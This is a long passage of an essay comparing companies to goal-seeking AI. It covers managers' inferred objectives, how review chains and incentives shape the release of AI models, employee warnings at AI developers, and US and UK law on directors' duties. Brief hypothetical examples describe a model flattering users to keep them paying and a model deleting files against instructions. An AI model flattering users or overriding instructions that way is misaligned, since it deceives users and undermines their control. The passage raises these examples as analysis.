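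Their method is called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies a reward and the machine learns which actions earn the most of it. The inverse method starts with the actions and looks for a reward that would explain them. As *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) explains, the simplest versions treat someone's observed behaviour as a policy that reflects what the person values. Applied to companies, the idea is roughly as follows:

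1. Record the situation each company was in and how much it then invested and borrowed.
2. Propose an objective, such as profit plus some weight on the company's size.
3. Work out what a manager with that objective would have done in the same situations.
4. Adjust the weights until the predicted decisions match the real ones as closely as possible.

Most standard models of value maximisation failed to explain the data. According to Nikolov and colleagues, this is because managers act as though the shadow cost of capital were lower than it is. The shadow cost of capital is the full cost of tying up another dollar in the business, including the return it could have earned elsewhere. Suppose a company could earn 10% on other investments of equal risk. A manager maximising the firm's value would refuse to build a data centre expected to earn 8%. A manager who keeps building such data centres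 is acting as though capital cost 8% or less. The bias remained after the researchers allowed for financial frictions (such as difficulty in borrowing), the importance of intangible assets, behavioural factors and ESG.

According to a study from HEC Lausanne, managers care a lot about profits but invest more than would maximise them. Nikolov's explanation is that they like to build empires, because chief executives' pay rises with the assets they manage. The study also found that executives see meeting environmental standards as a cost, but social and governance measures as benefits.

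We may not be able to tell from the decisions alone whether managers enjoy size or underestimate what it costs. Schürhoff, in a summary for a talk on the study, wrote that managers "appear to underestimate investment costs", which sounds more like a mistake than a preference for size. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) makes a related criticism of inverse reinforcement learning in general, arguing that it can represent that someone values an outcome but not why. The difference matters to a board because better information could correct a mistake, while a preference for size might require a different pay scheme or chief executive.

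The study is better evidence against pure value maximisation than against the idea that companies have goals. The method fits an objective to companies' decisions, and could do so even if those decisions came out of bargaining within a coalition. The study also covers investment and finance at listed companies in general, rather than safety decisions at AI developers. If the finding carries over to AI, it should worry critics of the industry more than it reassures them, because a manager who invests more than is good for shareholders would build more data centres and train larger models than a strict profit-maximiser would.

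### Do companies resist correction?

O'Reilly's main example is Purdue Pharma, which successfully lobbied regulators to limit the warnings doctors received about its opioid painkiller OxyContin. Purdue eventually faced penalties, but only after most of the damage had happened. Even Armour and colleagues expect an unrestrained profit-seeking firm to behave this way.

A company doesn't have to be an optimiser to behave this way. Cyert and March thought companies dislike uncertainty and try to make their surroundings more predictable, for example through long-term contracts and industry conventions. A new safety rule can threaten a company's plans even if it would cost little, so even a company with no clear goal might oppose it.

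But companies are much easier to correct than the paperclip machine. Shareholders can replace the directors, customers can leave, courts can award damages, and a government can withdraw a licence or break the company up. Companies are also slow, because their plans have to pass through budgets, contracts and meetings, and this gives outsiders time to object. Above all, companies are made up of people who can refuse. An engineer who thinks a model is dangerous can argue, resign or contact a regulator, whereas no part of the paperclip machine has any goal besides making paperclips.

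These checks weaken if a company automates its work. Stross observed in 2017 that companies were rapidly replacing human employees with software. An AI developer whose models do most of its engineering has fewer engineers who could refuse, and it can act faster than the people trying to supervise it.

### Can markets produce profit-seeking that nobody intends?

Even if everyone in every company has mixed motives, competition may remove the companies that do not make money. Armen Alchian made this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they choose at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only cars still moving are on that road, and an observer might think their drivers had planned the route. Similarly, surviving companies may look as if they were seeking profit even if they made it by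 luck or imitation.

Stross relies on an informal version of this argument when he says companies without money get eaten. As evidence, he says a typical company's life on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, has fallen from 60 years in the 1950s to less than 20. But a company can leave the index by shrinking, without dying or changing its goals.

Alchian's argument also supports a weaker conclusion than the paperclip comparison needs. A company has to make enough money to survive, but it has to make as much as possible only if competition is so fierce that anything less would put it out of business. O'Reilly likes to say that money in a business is like petrol in a car, needed for the trip but not its purpose. Alchian's travellers show that even if this is true of every driver, the location of the petrol can still determine where they all end up.

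Selection is especially bad at rewarding precautions against rare disasters. Suppose a rival buys the $2 billion-a-year safeguard that the hypothetical developer declined. With a 1% risk of an accident each year, the careless developer has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, and it saves $20 billion over that time. Investors will usually conclude that it is better run than its rival, which has higher costs. If an accident does happen, the careless developer's losses in the market come too late to help the victims.

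The strength of this pressure on AI developers depends on their investors. A company running at a loss, as Anthropic was for most of 2026, survives by persuading investors that it will be worth more later. They may reward a reputation for safety if they think it will attract customers, or rapid growth if they think one company will take most of the market. A founder with enough money and voting power can ignore investors for a while, and may use that freedom to be more careful or more reckless.

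### Where the comparison helps and where it misleads

The comparison is most useful for explaining how an organisation can do harm that none of its members wants. It also suggests why replacing a chief executive, or adding a public purpose to a company's charter, might change little if the company still depends on the same investors and faces the same rivals. If the behavioural theory is right, such reforms should work best in companies with money to spare and be hardest to sustain when money is short.

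Chiang's comparison is less useful as an argument about whether advanced AI is dangerous. He thinks technologists fear a ruthless AI because they picture it behaving like their own companies. That may explain why they find the danger easy to imagine, but they could still be right about it.

O'Reilly's claim that AI will inherit its maker's objectives also conflates the two problems that Weitzel separates. A model that deletes a customer's files against instructions fails both the customer and the developer, so a profit-seeking developer has a strong reason to fix it. But a model that keeps users paying by flattering them may increase the developer's income. Better engineering can help prevent the deletions, but it will not stop the flattery unless somebody gives the developer a reason to stop it.

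Remedies also don't transfer easily between companies and machines. A commenter on *AGI Alignment Should Solve Corporate Alignment* points out that many proposals for controlling AI assume that engineers can copy the system, monitor its internal reasoning or write its goal as a mathematical formula, none of which is possible with a company. The commenter also warns that picturing an AI as a group of people can lead to wrong predictions, because people get bored and stop paying attention, while AI systems fail in other ways, such as fitting their training data so closely that their predictions about anything new are useless.

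## How does a chain of command affect what a firm decides to release?

When an employee warns that a model is dangerous, the warning's effect on the model's release depends on how many managers it passes through, who can block the release, and what the company pays those people for.

### Why firms give orders, and what gets lost

Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, argued that companies exist because coordinating work through market prices costs money. Within a company, a workman moves from one department to another because someone orders him to, not because a price has changed. A developer that bought each day's work separately would have to find out the going rate for every task and negotiate a contract for it. It also cannot predict far in advance what work it will need. It may hire a researcher in January to speed up training and need her in June to find out why a model deletes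 files. So it offers her a single contract, under which she takes a salary and agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

*The Logic of Economic Organization* (Williamson, 1988) restates Coase's argument that a firm stops growing when organising further transactions internally costs more than using the market. In 1967 Williamson had suggested that this cost rises partly because instructions get lost or distorted as they pass down the hierarchy. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) illustrates this with an example. If 90% of a top manager's instructions reach the next manager intact, and 95% of those reach the workers, then 85.5% of the original instructions reach the workers. With a 10% loss at each of four steps, about 66% would.

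Reports also lose information as they move up the chain of command. A tester might write that a model gave dangerous help in three of forty trials and that she does not know why. Her manager reports "some open issues, fixes under way", and his manager tells the chief executive that testing is on schedule. Nobody has lied. Williamson thought such losses would occur even when everyone wanted the same thing, and would be worse when they did not.

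Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn argue that every organisation eventually becomes uncontrollable because its leaders lose the information they need to find out what is wrong. Their argument rests on a computer simulation, and real executives can read the test results themselves, talk to the testers, or order unannounced checks. But examining one model this closely takes time that an executive also needs for the rest of the company.

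### How many people have to say yes?

Even an executive who receives perfect reports will sometimes misjudge a model. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) studies how an organisation's structure combines its members' mistakes. A good model here is one whose release would do more good than harm. Suppose that each reviewer approves 80% of good models and 20% of bad ones, and that reviewers make their mistakes independently.

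In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a second reviewer looks only at models the first has approved, and the firm releases a model only if both approve it. If each reviewer independently approves 80% of good models and 20% of bad ones, the firm releases 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of good models and 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of bad ones. In a polyarchy, either reviewer can approve a model alone. Both reject only 4% of good models and 64% of bad ones, so the firm releases 96% of good models and 36% of bad ones.

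| Who decides | Good models released | Bad models released |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 80% | 20% |
| Two who must both agree | 64% | 4% |
| Two who can each release alone | 96% | 36% |
| Five who can each release alone | over 99.9% | 67% |
| Five, of whom four must agree | 74% | 0.7% |

The best arrangement depends on how much harm a bad release does. If good and bad models are equally common, and a bad release does as much harm as a good one does good, the arrangements in the first three rows of the table do equally well. If a bad release does ten times as much harm, requiring two reviewers to agree produces an expected gain of 0.24 (0.64 minus ten times 0.04) for every pair of one good and one bad model, while letting either reviewer approve a release alone produces an expected loss of 2.64.

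The last row of the table follows from a rule in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (Sah, 1991). Under this rule, a committee should require the smallest number of approvals at which a project is worth accepting on average. With ten-to-one harm and these error rates, a committee of five should require four votes. It would do better than the chain of two on both counts, but it would take up more people's time.

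The table also applies only if reviewers can stop a release. If the chief executive can overrule the other reviewers, they are only his advisers. They may improve his judgement, but he can still release a bad model without their approval.

Strict review blocks good ideas along with bad ones. In Sah's example, almost all the major office equipment companies saw no attractive market for photocopiers, but Xerox did, and the public got them because Xerox needed nobody else's permission. Sah suspects that reviewers are especially likely to reject good projects that are unfamiliar, which is an argument for having many independent companies.

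But the same independence is dangerous when a single release can harm everyone. If five firms can each release a bad model alone, and each has an 80% chance of rejecting it, the chance that all five reject it is 0.8^5, or about 33%. At least one firm therefore releases it about 67% of the time, even if no firm is more careless than before. The calculation fits best when the firms face the same choice, such as whether to publish the weights of a model with a particular dangerous ability. It fits less well when a developer keeps the model on its own computers and can withdraw it.

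Sah points out that a reviewer in a polyarchy should set a stricter standard, since others may already have rejected the project and nobody will check it after approval. AI developers that treated a rival's hesitation as a warning would therefore release fewer than 67% of bad models. But a developer that badly wants to be first may see that hesitation as a chance to get ahead.

### When the reviewers have the same incentives

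A chain of two reviewers who each miss 20% of bad models lets through only 4% if their mistakes are independent, because the second reviewer catches most of what the first one missed. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, halfway between independent and identical, the chain passes 12%. If they always make the same mistakes, it passes 20%, the same as one reviewer alone.

Shared incentives can also make each reviewer more lenient. Suppose both get a bonus when a model ships, and each becomes willing to approve half of all bad models. Even if their mistakes remain independent, the pair now pass 25% of bad models. Five separate companies under the same pressure would release 97%. (If the five made identical mistakes the figure would be 50%, so similar thinking does less damage between rivals than inside a firm.)

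Money can make reviewers agree, and so can group discussion. Sah cites research in which people who discussed some data changed their interpretations to fit the group's, even when they had nothing to gain and the group was wrong. A company can reduce this conformity by having reviewers write down their judgements before they discuss them.

### Paying for what managers can count

A company might try to solve the problem by paying people to be careful, but it would need a way to measure care. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, explain why paying for the parts of a job a manager can measure may make people do the whole job worse. For example, a tester can spend her week running standard tests, which her manager counts, or looking for failures nobody has thought of, which he cannot count. On a fixed salary she may do a sensible amount of both. If he offers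 her $100 for each completed test, she gives up pay for every hour she spends looking for unknown failures, and a larger bonus draws her further from that work.

A company may do best to pay a fixed wage even when it has a good measure of output and its employees respond strongly to bonuses. It can also assign measurable work to one person and work that can't be measured to another. At an AI developer, this might mean a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on the launch. The team's findings would still have to pass up the chain of command to whoever decides whether to launch.

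Care is especially hard to reward in new technology. Sah notes that a new drug can take fifteen years or more to show results, and by then many of the people who approved it have left. A company also learns little about how a rejected project would have turned out, so a manager who delays a model can rarely prove she was right.

Measuring safety directly runs into Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A team that earns a bonus when its model passes a safety test has a reason to train the model on similar questions until it passes. The score then becomes a worse guide to how the model will behave elsewhere.

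The US bank Wells Fargo pressed branch staff to meet sales targets, and many met them by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. According to a 2016 order by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, the bank's own analysis found about 1.5 million deposit accounts and 565,000 credit card applications that customers may not have authorised. The bank dismissed about 5,300 employees.

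The accounts in that analysis had earned the bank only about $2.4 million in fees. It paid $185 million in penalties in 2016 and another $3 billion in 2020 to settle federal investigations into its sales practices. The targets therefore served shareholders badly as well as customers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission found that the bank had also presented its sales figures to investors as evidence of success, so the false accounts were reported up the chain as good news. But an investigation by the bank's independent directors reported in 2017 that the board had learned how many employees had been dismissed, 5,300, only through the 2016 settlements.

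### Boeing's second reviewer

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The US House transportation committee published its final report on the crashes in September 2020.

Boeing had strong reasons to avoid anything that would require pilots of older 737s to train in a simulator. The committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if such training proved necessary. It also found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and considered the result catastrophic. Boeing did not tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had to certify the aircraft, about this.

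The FAA had to approve the aircraft before it could fly, but it had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, whom the company still paid, so the review was only partly independent of Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey that the committee obtained, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

The Department of Justice placed the blame more narrowly. In a 2021 agreement under which Boeing paid more than $2.5 billion, it said that two of the company's technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, and that senior management had not facilitated this. The committee's survey makes it hard to believe that the pressure reached only two people, though it cannot show that pressure caused any particular decision about MCAS. (A Delaware court later let shareholders sue the directors for neglecting to monitor safety.)

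We can't tell from either case how often chains of command fail, because congressional committees don't write reports about the bad products that managers quietly stop.

### Can employees stop a release?

Mills (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many staff at the two companies no longer believed the most powerful internal models could be released safely. Some with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Mills relied on more than two dozen sources, too few to show how common these views are. OpenAI answered that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back "even when it costs us".

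AI researchers have more influence over their employers than most workers do. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that the best are so scarce that some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised, and staff say they helped push the company towards accepting regulation. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that such objections work partly because companies fear losing the people they need. But OpenAI attributes its change of policy to what it sees in its own technology, and Curi's sources say that executives were also adapting to a political backlash.

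These examples concern politics and regulation, where an executive can give way without delaying a product. Leaving may be the only step that researchers who object to a release can take on their own authority. Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers publicly quit both OpenAI and Anthropic in a single week of February 2026. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and attacked its safety practices, and several colleagues who stayed endorsed his concerns. A resignation can alert the public, but the company then makes its next decision without the person who objected.

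Until 2024, employees leaving OpenAI also risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to promise never to criticise the company. The journalist Kelsey Piper revealed this in Vox in May of that year. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, expected to give up most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested shares. It removed the provision and released former employees from the promise unless the promise bound both sides.

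California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced AI models that took effect in January 2026, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to the public arising from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and regularly share the reports with their officers and directors, so that warnings reach the top without passing through several layers of managers who might soften them.

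SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who discovers a danger may have to rely on more general laws. The protections apply to reports made to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to conversations with journalists or outside researchers.

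In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who had raised concerns about new model designs that might be harder to monitor. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected them of leaking secrets to an outside safety researcher, and said it fired them for breaking rules on sensitive information, not for speaking out. All three deny sharing confidential information. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to raise safety concerns.

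A developer has good reason to protect its designs, because a leak could help a less careful rival. But a rule against unapproved contact with outsiders lets the company choose who hears its staff's doubts. The three asked OpenAI's board in October to work with external safety organisations. Korbak wants clear rules on what staff may tell an outside auditor. Such rules would reduce the conflict between secrecy and oversight without letting employees publish whatever they liked.

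### Employees who own shares

Shares give employees part of the reward for an early release. If a researcher owns $4 million of her employer's shares and a delay would cut the price by 5%, the delay costs her $200,000. If an early release causes a disaster, she can lose at most $4 million on the shares, so her financial position is much like that of Shavell's judgment-proof company.

She may still speak up if she cares about the people at risk, and a large fortune makes it easier to give up a salary. Her shares constrain her most when she has not yet earned them outright or cannot sell them. A stock market listing can therefore make her more independent once she is free to sell, though it also lets her see every day how much bad news lowers the share price. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price in early trading on the day Mills's article appeared, according to IBTimes UK's *AI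 Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, although there is no evidence that the article caused the fall.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI developers signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter that, according to Hindustan Times, called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up. This is good evidence that owning shares does not stop employees from expressing concern in public. But a slowdown that covered every developer would not put the signatories' employers behind their rivals, so the signatories' shares might lose relatively little value. Asking their own company to hold back a finished model while competitors carry on would be a harder test of whether owning shares keeps employees quiet.

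Staff pressure can also work against restraint, as it did in November 2023, when most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed. A company that wants its employees to act as a check on releases could give some of them a veto and not tie their pay to the share price or the launch date. Their approval would then be closer than a petition to the independent second review in Sah and Stiglitz's model.

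## Does the law oblige directors to maximise profit?

The board of directors can stop a release, which most employees cannot do. Delaware's judges expect directors of an ordinary company to work for the shareholders' benefit, but they almost never intervene because the company made less money than it could have, and the exceptions are narrow. This weakens the common explanation that a board would let a risky release go ahead because the law obliges directors to make as much money as possible for shareholders.

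### Henry Ford's testimony

The claim usually rests on Dodge v. Ford Motor Co., a 1919 Michigan Supreme Court decision. In *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (2023), the law professor Stephen Bainbridge describes how the dispute began. Ford Motor earned almost $60 million in its 1916 financial year. Henry Ford owned 59% of the shares, and the brothers John and Horace Dodge owned 5% each. The Dodges had used their dividends to start a rival car company. Henry Ford then stopped the special dividends and announced that the company would spend its cash on lowering car prices and building an enormous factory. The brothers sued to get a dividend and stop the factory.

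Ford had good commercial reasons for his policies. The factory would lower his costs, cheaper cars would hurt competitors, and his wage of $5 a day had cut staff turnover from over 400% a year to 15%. But he testified that his aim was to do as much good as possible for everybody and "incidentally to make money". The court took him at his word and held that directors may choose how to pursue profit for the shareholders but may not replace that aim with another. They could build a hospital for employees, for example, but could not run the company on a general plan to benefit mankind at the shareholders' expense.

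The court made Ford Motor pay a dividend but let it build the factory. In *Dodge v. Ford* (2021), Mark Roe argues that stopping the factory had been one of the Dodges' main aims, so they lost an important part of the case. Roe also suggests that Ford hid his commercial motives because admitting that he was sharing a monopoly's profits with his workers would have damaged the company's reputation with them and with car buyers. Bainbridge thinks the court would probably have approved Ford's plans if he had defended them as good business.

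### What judges decline to review

Under the business judgment rule, courts do not second-guess informed, good-faith decisions by directors who have no conflict of interest. Bainbridge imagines a cigarette company whose board stops all advertising, knowing that sales will fall. A shareholder who sued would almost certainly lose. In a 1968 case, a shareholder complained that the Chicago Cubs baseball team was losing money by refusing to install lights for night games, allegedly because its president cared about the neighbourhood. An Illinois court declined to decide whether the refusal was a mistake.

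The rule protects most spending on safety. The directors of the hypothetical developer discussed earlier could spend $2 billion a year on a safeguard that reduced the company's own expected losses by only $0.5 billion. They could explain that customers and regulators would trust the company more, and a court would be unlikely to check the arithmetic. They would be less protected if they made a statement like Ford's testimony in the minutes, saying that the safeguard would leave shareholders $1.5 billion a year worse off, with no benefit to them even in the long run, and that the board was buying it purely to protect strangers.

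The rule gives the same protection to a board that hurries. Judges justify the rule partly by arguing that shareholders can spread their money over many companies, so they may benefit when each company takes risks. That argument hardly applies to people outside the company who bear the risk without sharing the profit.

In eBay v. Newmark (2010), a Delaware case, the directors were as frank as Ford about not maximising profit. The shareholders of craigslist, a classified-advertising company, were its founder Craig Newmark, its chief executive Jim Buckmaster, and eBay. Newmark and Buckmaster ran it largely as a community service. After eBay launched a competing site, they adopted a poison pill to protect craigslist's culture from eBay. The court cancelled the pill, holding that directors of a for-profit company could not use it to defend a policy that openly rejected maximising the company's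 value for its shareholders. But the court did not order craigslist to charge for more advertisements. According to Bainbridge, the court also promised in its opinion not to question rational judgments that charitable gifts, higher pay or a particular culture would ultimately benefit shareholders.

### When the company is for sale

Directors have much less freedom once they decide to sell the company for cash. In the leading case, the cosmetics company Revlon had tried to fend off a hostile bidder, Pantry Pride, partly by buying back some of its shares with debt notes. The notes then fell in price. When Pantry Pride offered $56.25 a share, the board agreed to sell to an investment firm, Forstmann Little, for $57.25. Forstmann promised to support the price of the notes, and the board gave it terms that hindered further bidding.

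In 1986, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty. As the Delaware judge Travis Laster explains in *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a board may consider other groups when this also benefits shareholders, but once it is auctioning the company it must seek the best price for them. Suppose an AI developer organised as an ordinary corporation receives two equally reliable cash offers, one of $100 billion and one of $90 billion from a buyer with a much better safety record. If its board has decided to sell, it cannot accept the lower offer for the public's sake. (At OpenAI Group and Anthropic the duty is different, since the statute that Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, quotes tells directors of public benefit corporations to balance several interests.)

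### Stout and Strine

The law professor Lynn Stout argued in *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012) that US law imposes no enforceable duty on directors of public companies to maximise profit or the share price. She argued that the business judgment rule lets them pursue any lawful aim, including the good of employees or society. In *The Myth of Maximizing Shareholder Value* (2016), she called shareholder primacy "a managerial choice".

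Stout also pointed out that companies' charters almost never name shareholder wealth as their purpose, although founders could easily write it in. Bainbridge replies that founders don't need to, because the law already assumes it. Its absence is weak evidence for either side, because most founders copy a standard phrase allowing the company to conduct any lawful business.

Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, took the opposite view. In 2012 he said that the duty of loyalty requires directors to pursue "a good faith strategy to maximize profits for the stockholders" (quoted in Rhee 2018). In *The Dangers of Denial* (2015), he based his argument on who has power over directors. Delaware law lets stockholders elect directors and sue them on the company's behalf, but gives employees, customers and neighbours neither power. He thought it was dangerous to pretend that directors who answer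 only to stockholders would protect everyone else, because the public might then neglect the regulations that could protect them.

Much of the disagreement is about whether a duty that courts will not enforce is still a duty. Laster distinguishes the standard of conduct, what directors ought to do, from the standard of review, the test a court applies afterwards. If parents tell a babysitter to put their child to bed at eight but promise never to check, Strine would say that she has a duty to do it, while Stout would point out that nothing happens if she doesn't. The difference matters because some directors take their duties seriously even when nobody can enforce them, and directors who want an excuse can tell safety staff that the law left them no choice.

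Stout and Strine agree that directors have wide discretion over ordinary business decisions. Stout also accepts that directors must seek the best price when they sell a public company to a private owner, but adds that they have no obligation to sell. Since leaving the bench, Strine has become more sympathetic to changing company law. According to Laster, Strine argued in 2021 that companies' political power had made outside regulation less effective, though he still thought directors had to advance stockholders' interests.

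Stout's account is the better guide to what would happen in court if an AI developer's board delayed a model. But the people who can replace the directors are usually shareholders, so Strine's account is more useful for predicting whether the board would want to delay it.

### Must directors consider shareholders' other investments?

Most of Meta's public shareholders are large institutions that own shares in many companies. James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that directors' duty to such investors requires them to consider how Meta affects the rest of the economy, including the harm that its platforms allegedly do to teenagers and to public health.

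Suppose an investor has $1,000 in an AI developer and $99,000 in other companies. A hurried release raises the developer's value by 10% but causes damage that lowers the value of her other shares by 1%. She gains $100 on the developer and loses $990 on the rest. On McRitchie's theory, the developer's directors would have to consider both the gain and the loss.

Laster dismissed the case in April 2024. He held that directors owe their duties to stockholders as investors in that particular company, so the $990 would not count. In the Revlon case, many stockholders probably also owned the notes, yet the court did not let the board protect the notes at the expense of the share price. Laster also doubted that the theory would reliably help the public, since investors who own competing companies can gain from weaker competition.

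Laster also gave the practical reason that if Delaware forced companies to reduce externalities, those that disliked the rule could reincorporate elsewhere. Lipton (2025) reports that some commentators already expect companies to leave because cases involving Elon Musk and others have made Delaware look less neutral. Companies can adopt McRitchie's theory in their charters, but a founder with most of the votes has little reason to agree to that.

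*Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024) accepts the result but argues that boards may still choose to consider such investors' wider interests. Many already do so, for example by keeping their company in one line of business because investors can diversify for themselves, even though a more varied company might be less likely to fail. Boards probably do have this freedom in practice, but one that openly reduced Meta's value to help shareholders' other investments would risk going beyond what Laster's reasoning allows.

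The decision is stricter about breaking the law. Laster rejects the idea that directors may treat a fine as a business cost. Directors of a Delaware company who knowingly break the law for profit are disloyal to the company, however much the violation earns. A statute with small penalties can therefore restrain them more than the penalties alone would, as long as somebody can prove they knew they were breaking it. California's SB 53, for example, limits fines to $1 million per violation, which a large developer could easily afford. If a violation let it release a model a month earlier, the extra revenue might be hundreds of times the fine.

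### The duty to watch for danger

Directors can also be liable for failing to monitor whether their company obeys the law. The 1996 Caremark case concerned the board of a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after a federal investigation into illegal payments to doctors. The Delaware judge wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that gives them the information they need about the company's legal compliance. The Delaware Supreme Court later said directors can be liable if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they set one up and then knowingly ignore it. Carelessness is not enough, so shareholders who brought these claims usually lost.

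Marchand v. Barnhill (2019) made the duty more demanding. Three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee responsible for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it, and that warnings known to managers never reached the directors. The company answered that it had to follow food safety regulations and that inspectors visited its plants. The Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream, so the directors needed their own system for monitoring it.

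A Delaware court applied the same reasoning in 2021, when it let Boeing's shareholders sue the directors over the 737 MAX. The shareholders alleged that before the first crash, the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss safety regularly. They also alleged that after that crash, the directors accepted management's assurances and treated the accident mainly as a public relations problem. The parties settled for $237.5 million, which insurers paid to Boeing.

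If a court treated dangerous abilities in a model as mission critical, a developer's board would need to do roughly the following:

1. Make a committee of directors responsible for the danger.
2. Receive test results on a fixed schedule, including results that management has not summarised.
3. Give safety staff a way to report serious warnings directly to directors.
4. Discuss the warnings and record what it decided to do about them.

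This would help the tester whose finding of three dangerous results in forty trials was reduced to "some open issues" as it passed up through management. But directors who studied her findings in good faith and released the model anyway would normally have fulfilled the duty.

It is also unclear how far Delaware's duty of oversight extends to AI. The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026) argues that the duty fills the gap left by Congress, which has passed no comprehensive AI law. But courts have enforced the duty most readily when directors neglected a legal requirement, and have been reluctant to punish them for misjudging ordinary business risks. It is therefore harder to hold directors liable for neglecting a danger that no law addresses.

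Stavros Gadinis suggests one way around this problem in *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026). He argues that when a jury finds a product unreasonably dangerous, the board can no longer treat the danger as an ordinary business risk. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury held Meta and YouTube liable for addictive designs that harmed a teenage user, and awarded $4.2 million against Meta and $1.8 million against YouTube. The plaintiffs in Raine v. OpenAI allege that the company refused its safety team more testing time to launch before a competitor. If that is true, it is the kind of warning a board should hear about. His approach works best for harms that many people suffer one at a time, because the board can learn from early verdicts, but it offers little protection against a disaster that happens only once.

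Even a successful oversight claim does not compensate victims, because shareholders bring it on the company's behalf and the company receives the money. The duty may also lead companies to keep better records rather than make safer products. According to the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), Texas now offers a legal defence to companies that can show they followed a risk management framework from NIST, the US standards agency. Good records help directors notice a problem, but a company can follow the framework on paper while its models remain dangerous.

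### Limits that leave the direction open

British law is more explicit about which other interests directors must consider. Section 172 of the UK Companies Act 2006 requires a director to promote the success of the company for the benefit of its shareholders as a whole and, in doing so, to consider matters such as the long term, employees, the community and the environment. Thirty US states have laws that mention similar interests, but Bainbridge notes that these laws only permit directors to consider those interests, and that legislatures passed most of the laws to help managers resist takeovers. The British duty is compulsory, but a director can fulfil it by considering the community's interests and then deciding against them. Neighbours and employees cannot enforce section 172 themselves.

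Gadinis finds the same openness throughout the US law that governs AI companies. A company's legal form gives its directors discretion and lets them decide how to use it. Directors must pay attention under the duty of oversight, but what they conclude is up to them. Securities law requires companies to be truthful with investors, not to make safe products.

The duty to be truthful is also easier to enforce against precise claims than vague ones. A court let investors sue over General Motors' claim that its Cruise self-driving cars had taken the "human out of the loop", because remote operators reportedly intervened every four or five miles. Courts dismissed legal claims over Tesla's phrase "absurdly safe" because they considered it sales talk. A developer that publishes exact test results therefore takes a greater legal risk than one that just calls its model safe. Gadinis reports that Meta's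 entire statement to investors about AI risk in 2025 was one sentence warning that its AI initiatives might not succeed.

Companies write their own rules for what the law leaves open. Gadinis reports that Microsoft has reviewed more than 900 proposed uses of AI under an internal procedure for sensitive cases, some of which reach the chief executive. He also gives an example of such rules failing. In June 2025, OpenAI's systems flagged an account for planning gun violence, and a safety team urged the company to notify the authorities. Its leaders closed the account instead, because the case did not meet their internal threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. The account's owner carried out a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. Gadinis thinks public law often copies companies' rules, which may eventually make the good ones permanent. Until then, companies can usually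 weaken the rules they wrote.

### What presses on directors instead

Directors who are legally free to delay a model may still lose their seats for doing so. Strine (2010) calls board elections the "ultimate accountability mechanism". Shareholders can also vote against executives' pay, and activist funds can campaign for new directors if large investors support them. Fund managers who invest other people's savings hold many of the votes. In *Can We Do Better by Ordinary Investors?*, Strine argues that these managers need incentives better aligned with ordinary savers' interest in lasting growth. At Meta, elections put pressure on the other directors but not on Mark Zuckerberg, who, according to Laster, held a majority of the votes with 13.6% of the shares.

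The risk of a takeover adds to the pressure at companies that no founder controls. If delaying a model's release lowers the share price, the company becomes cheaper for a bidder who would release it. When a board resists a bid, Delaware law allows it to consider the effects on employees, customers and perhaps the wider community, but only as far as this serves the shareholders.

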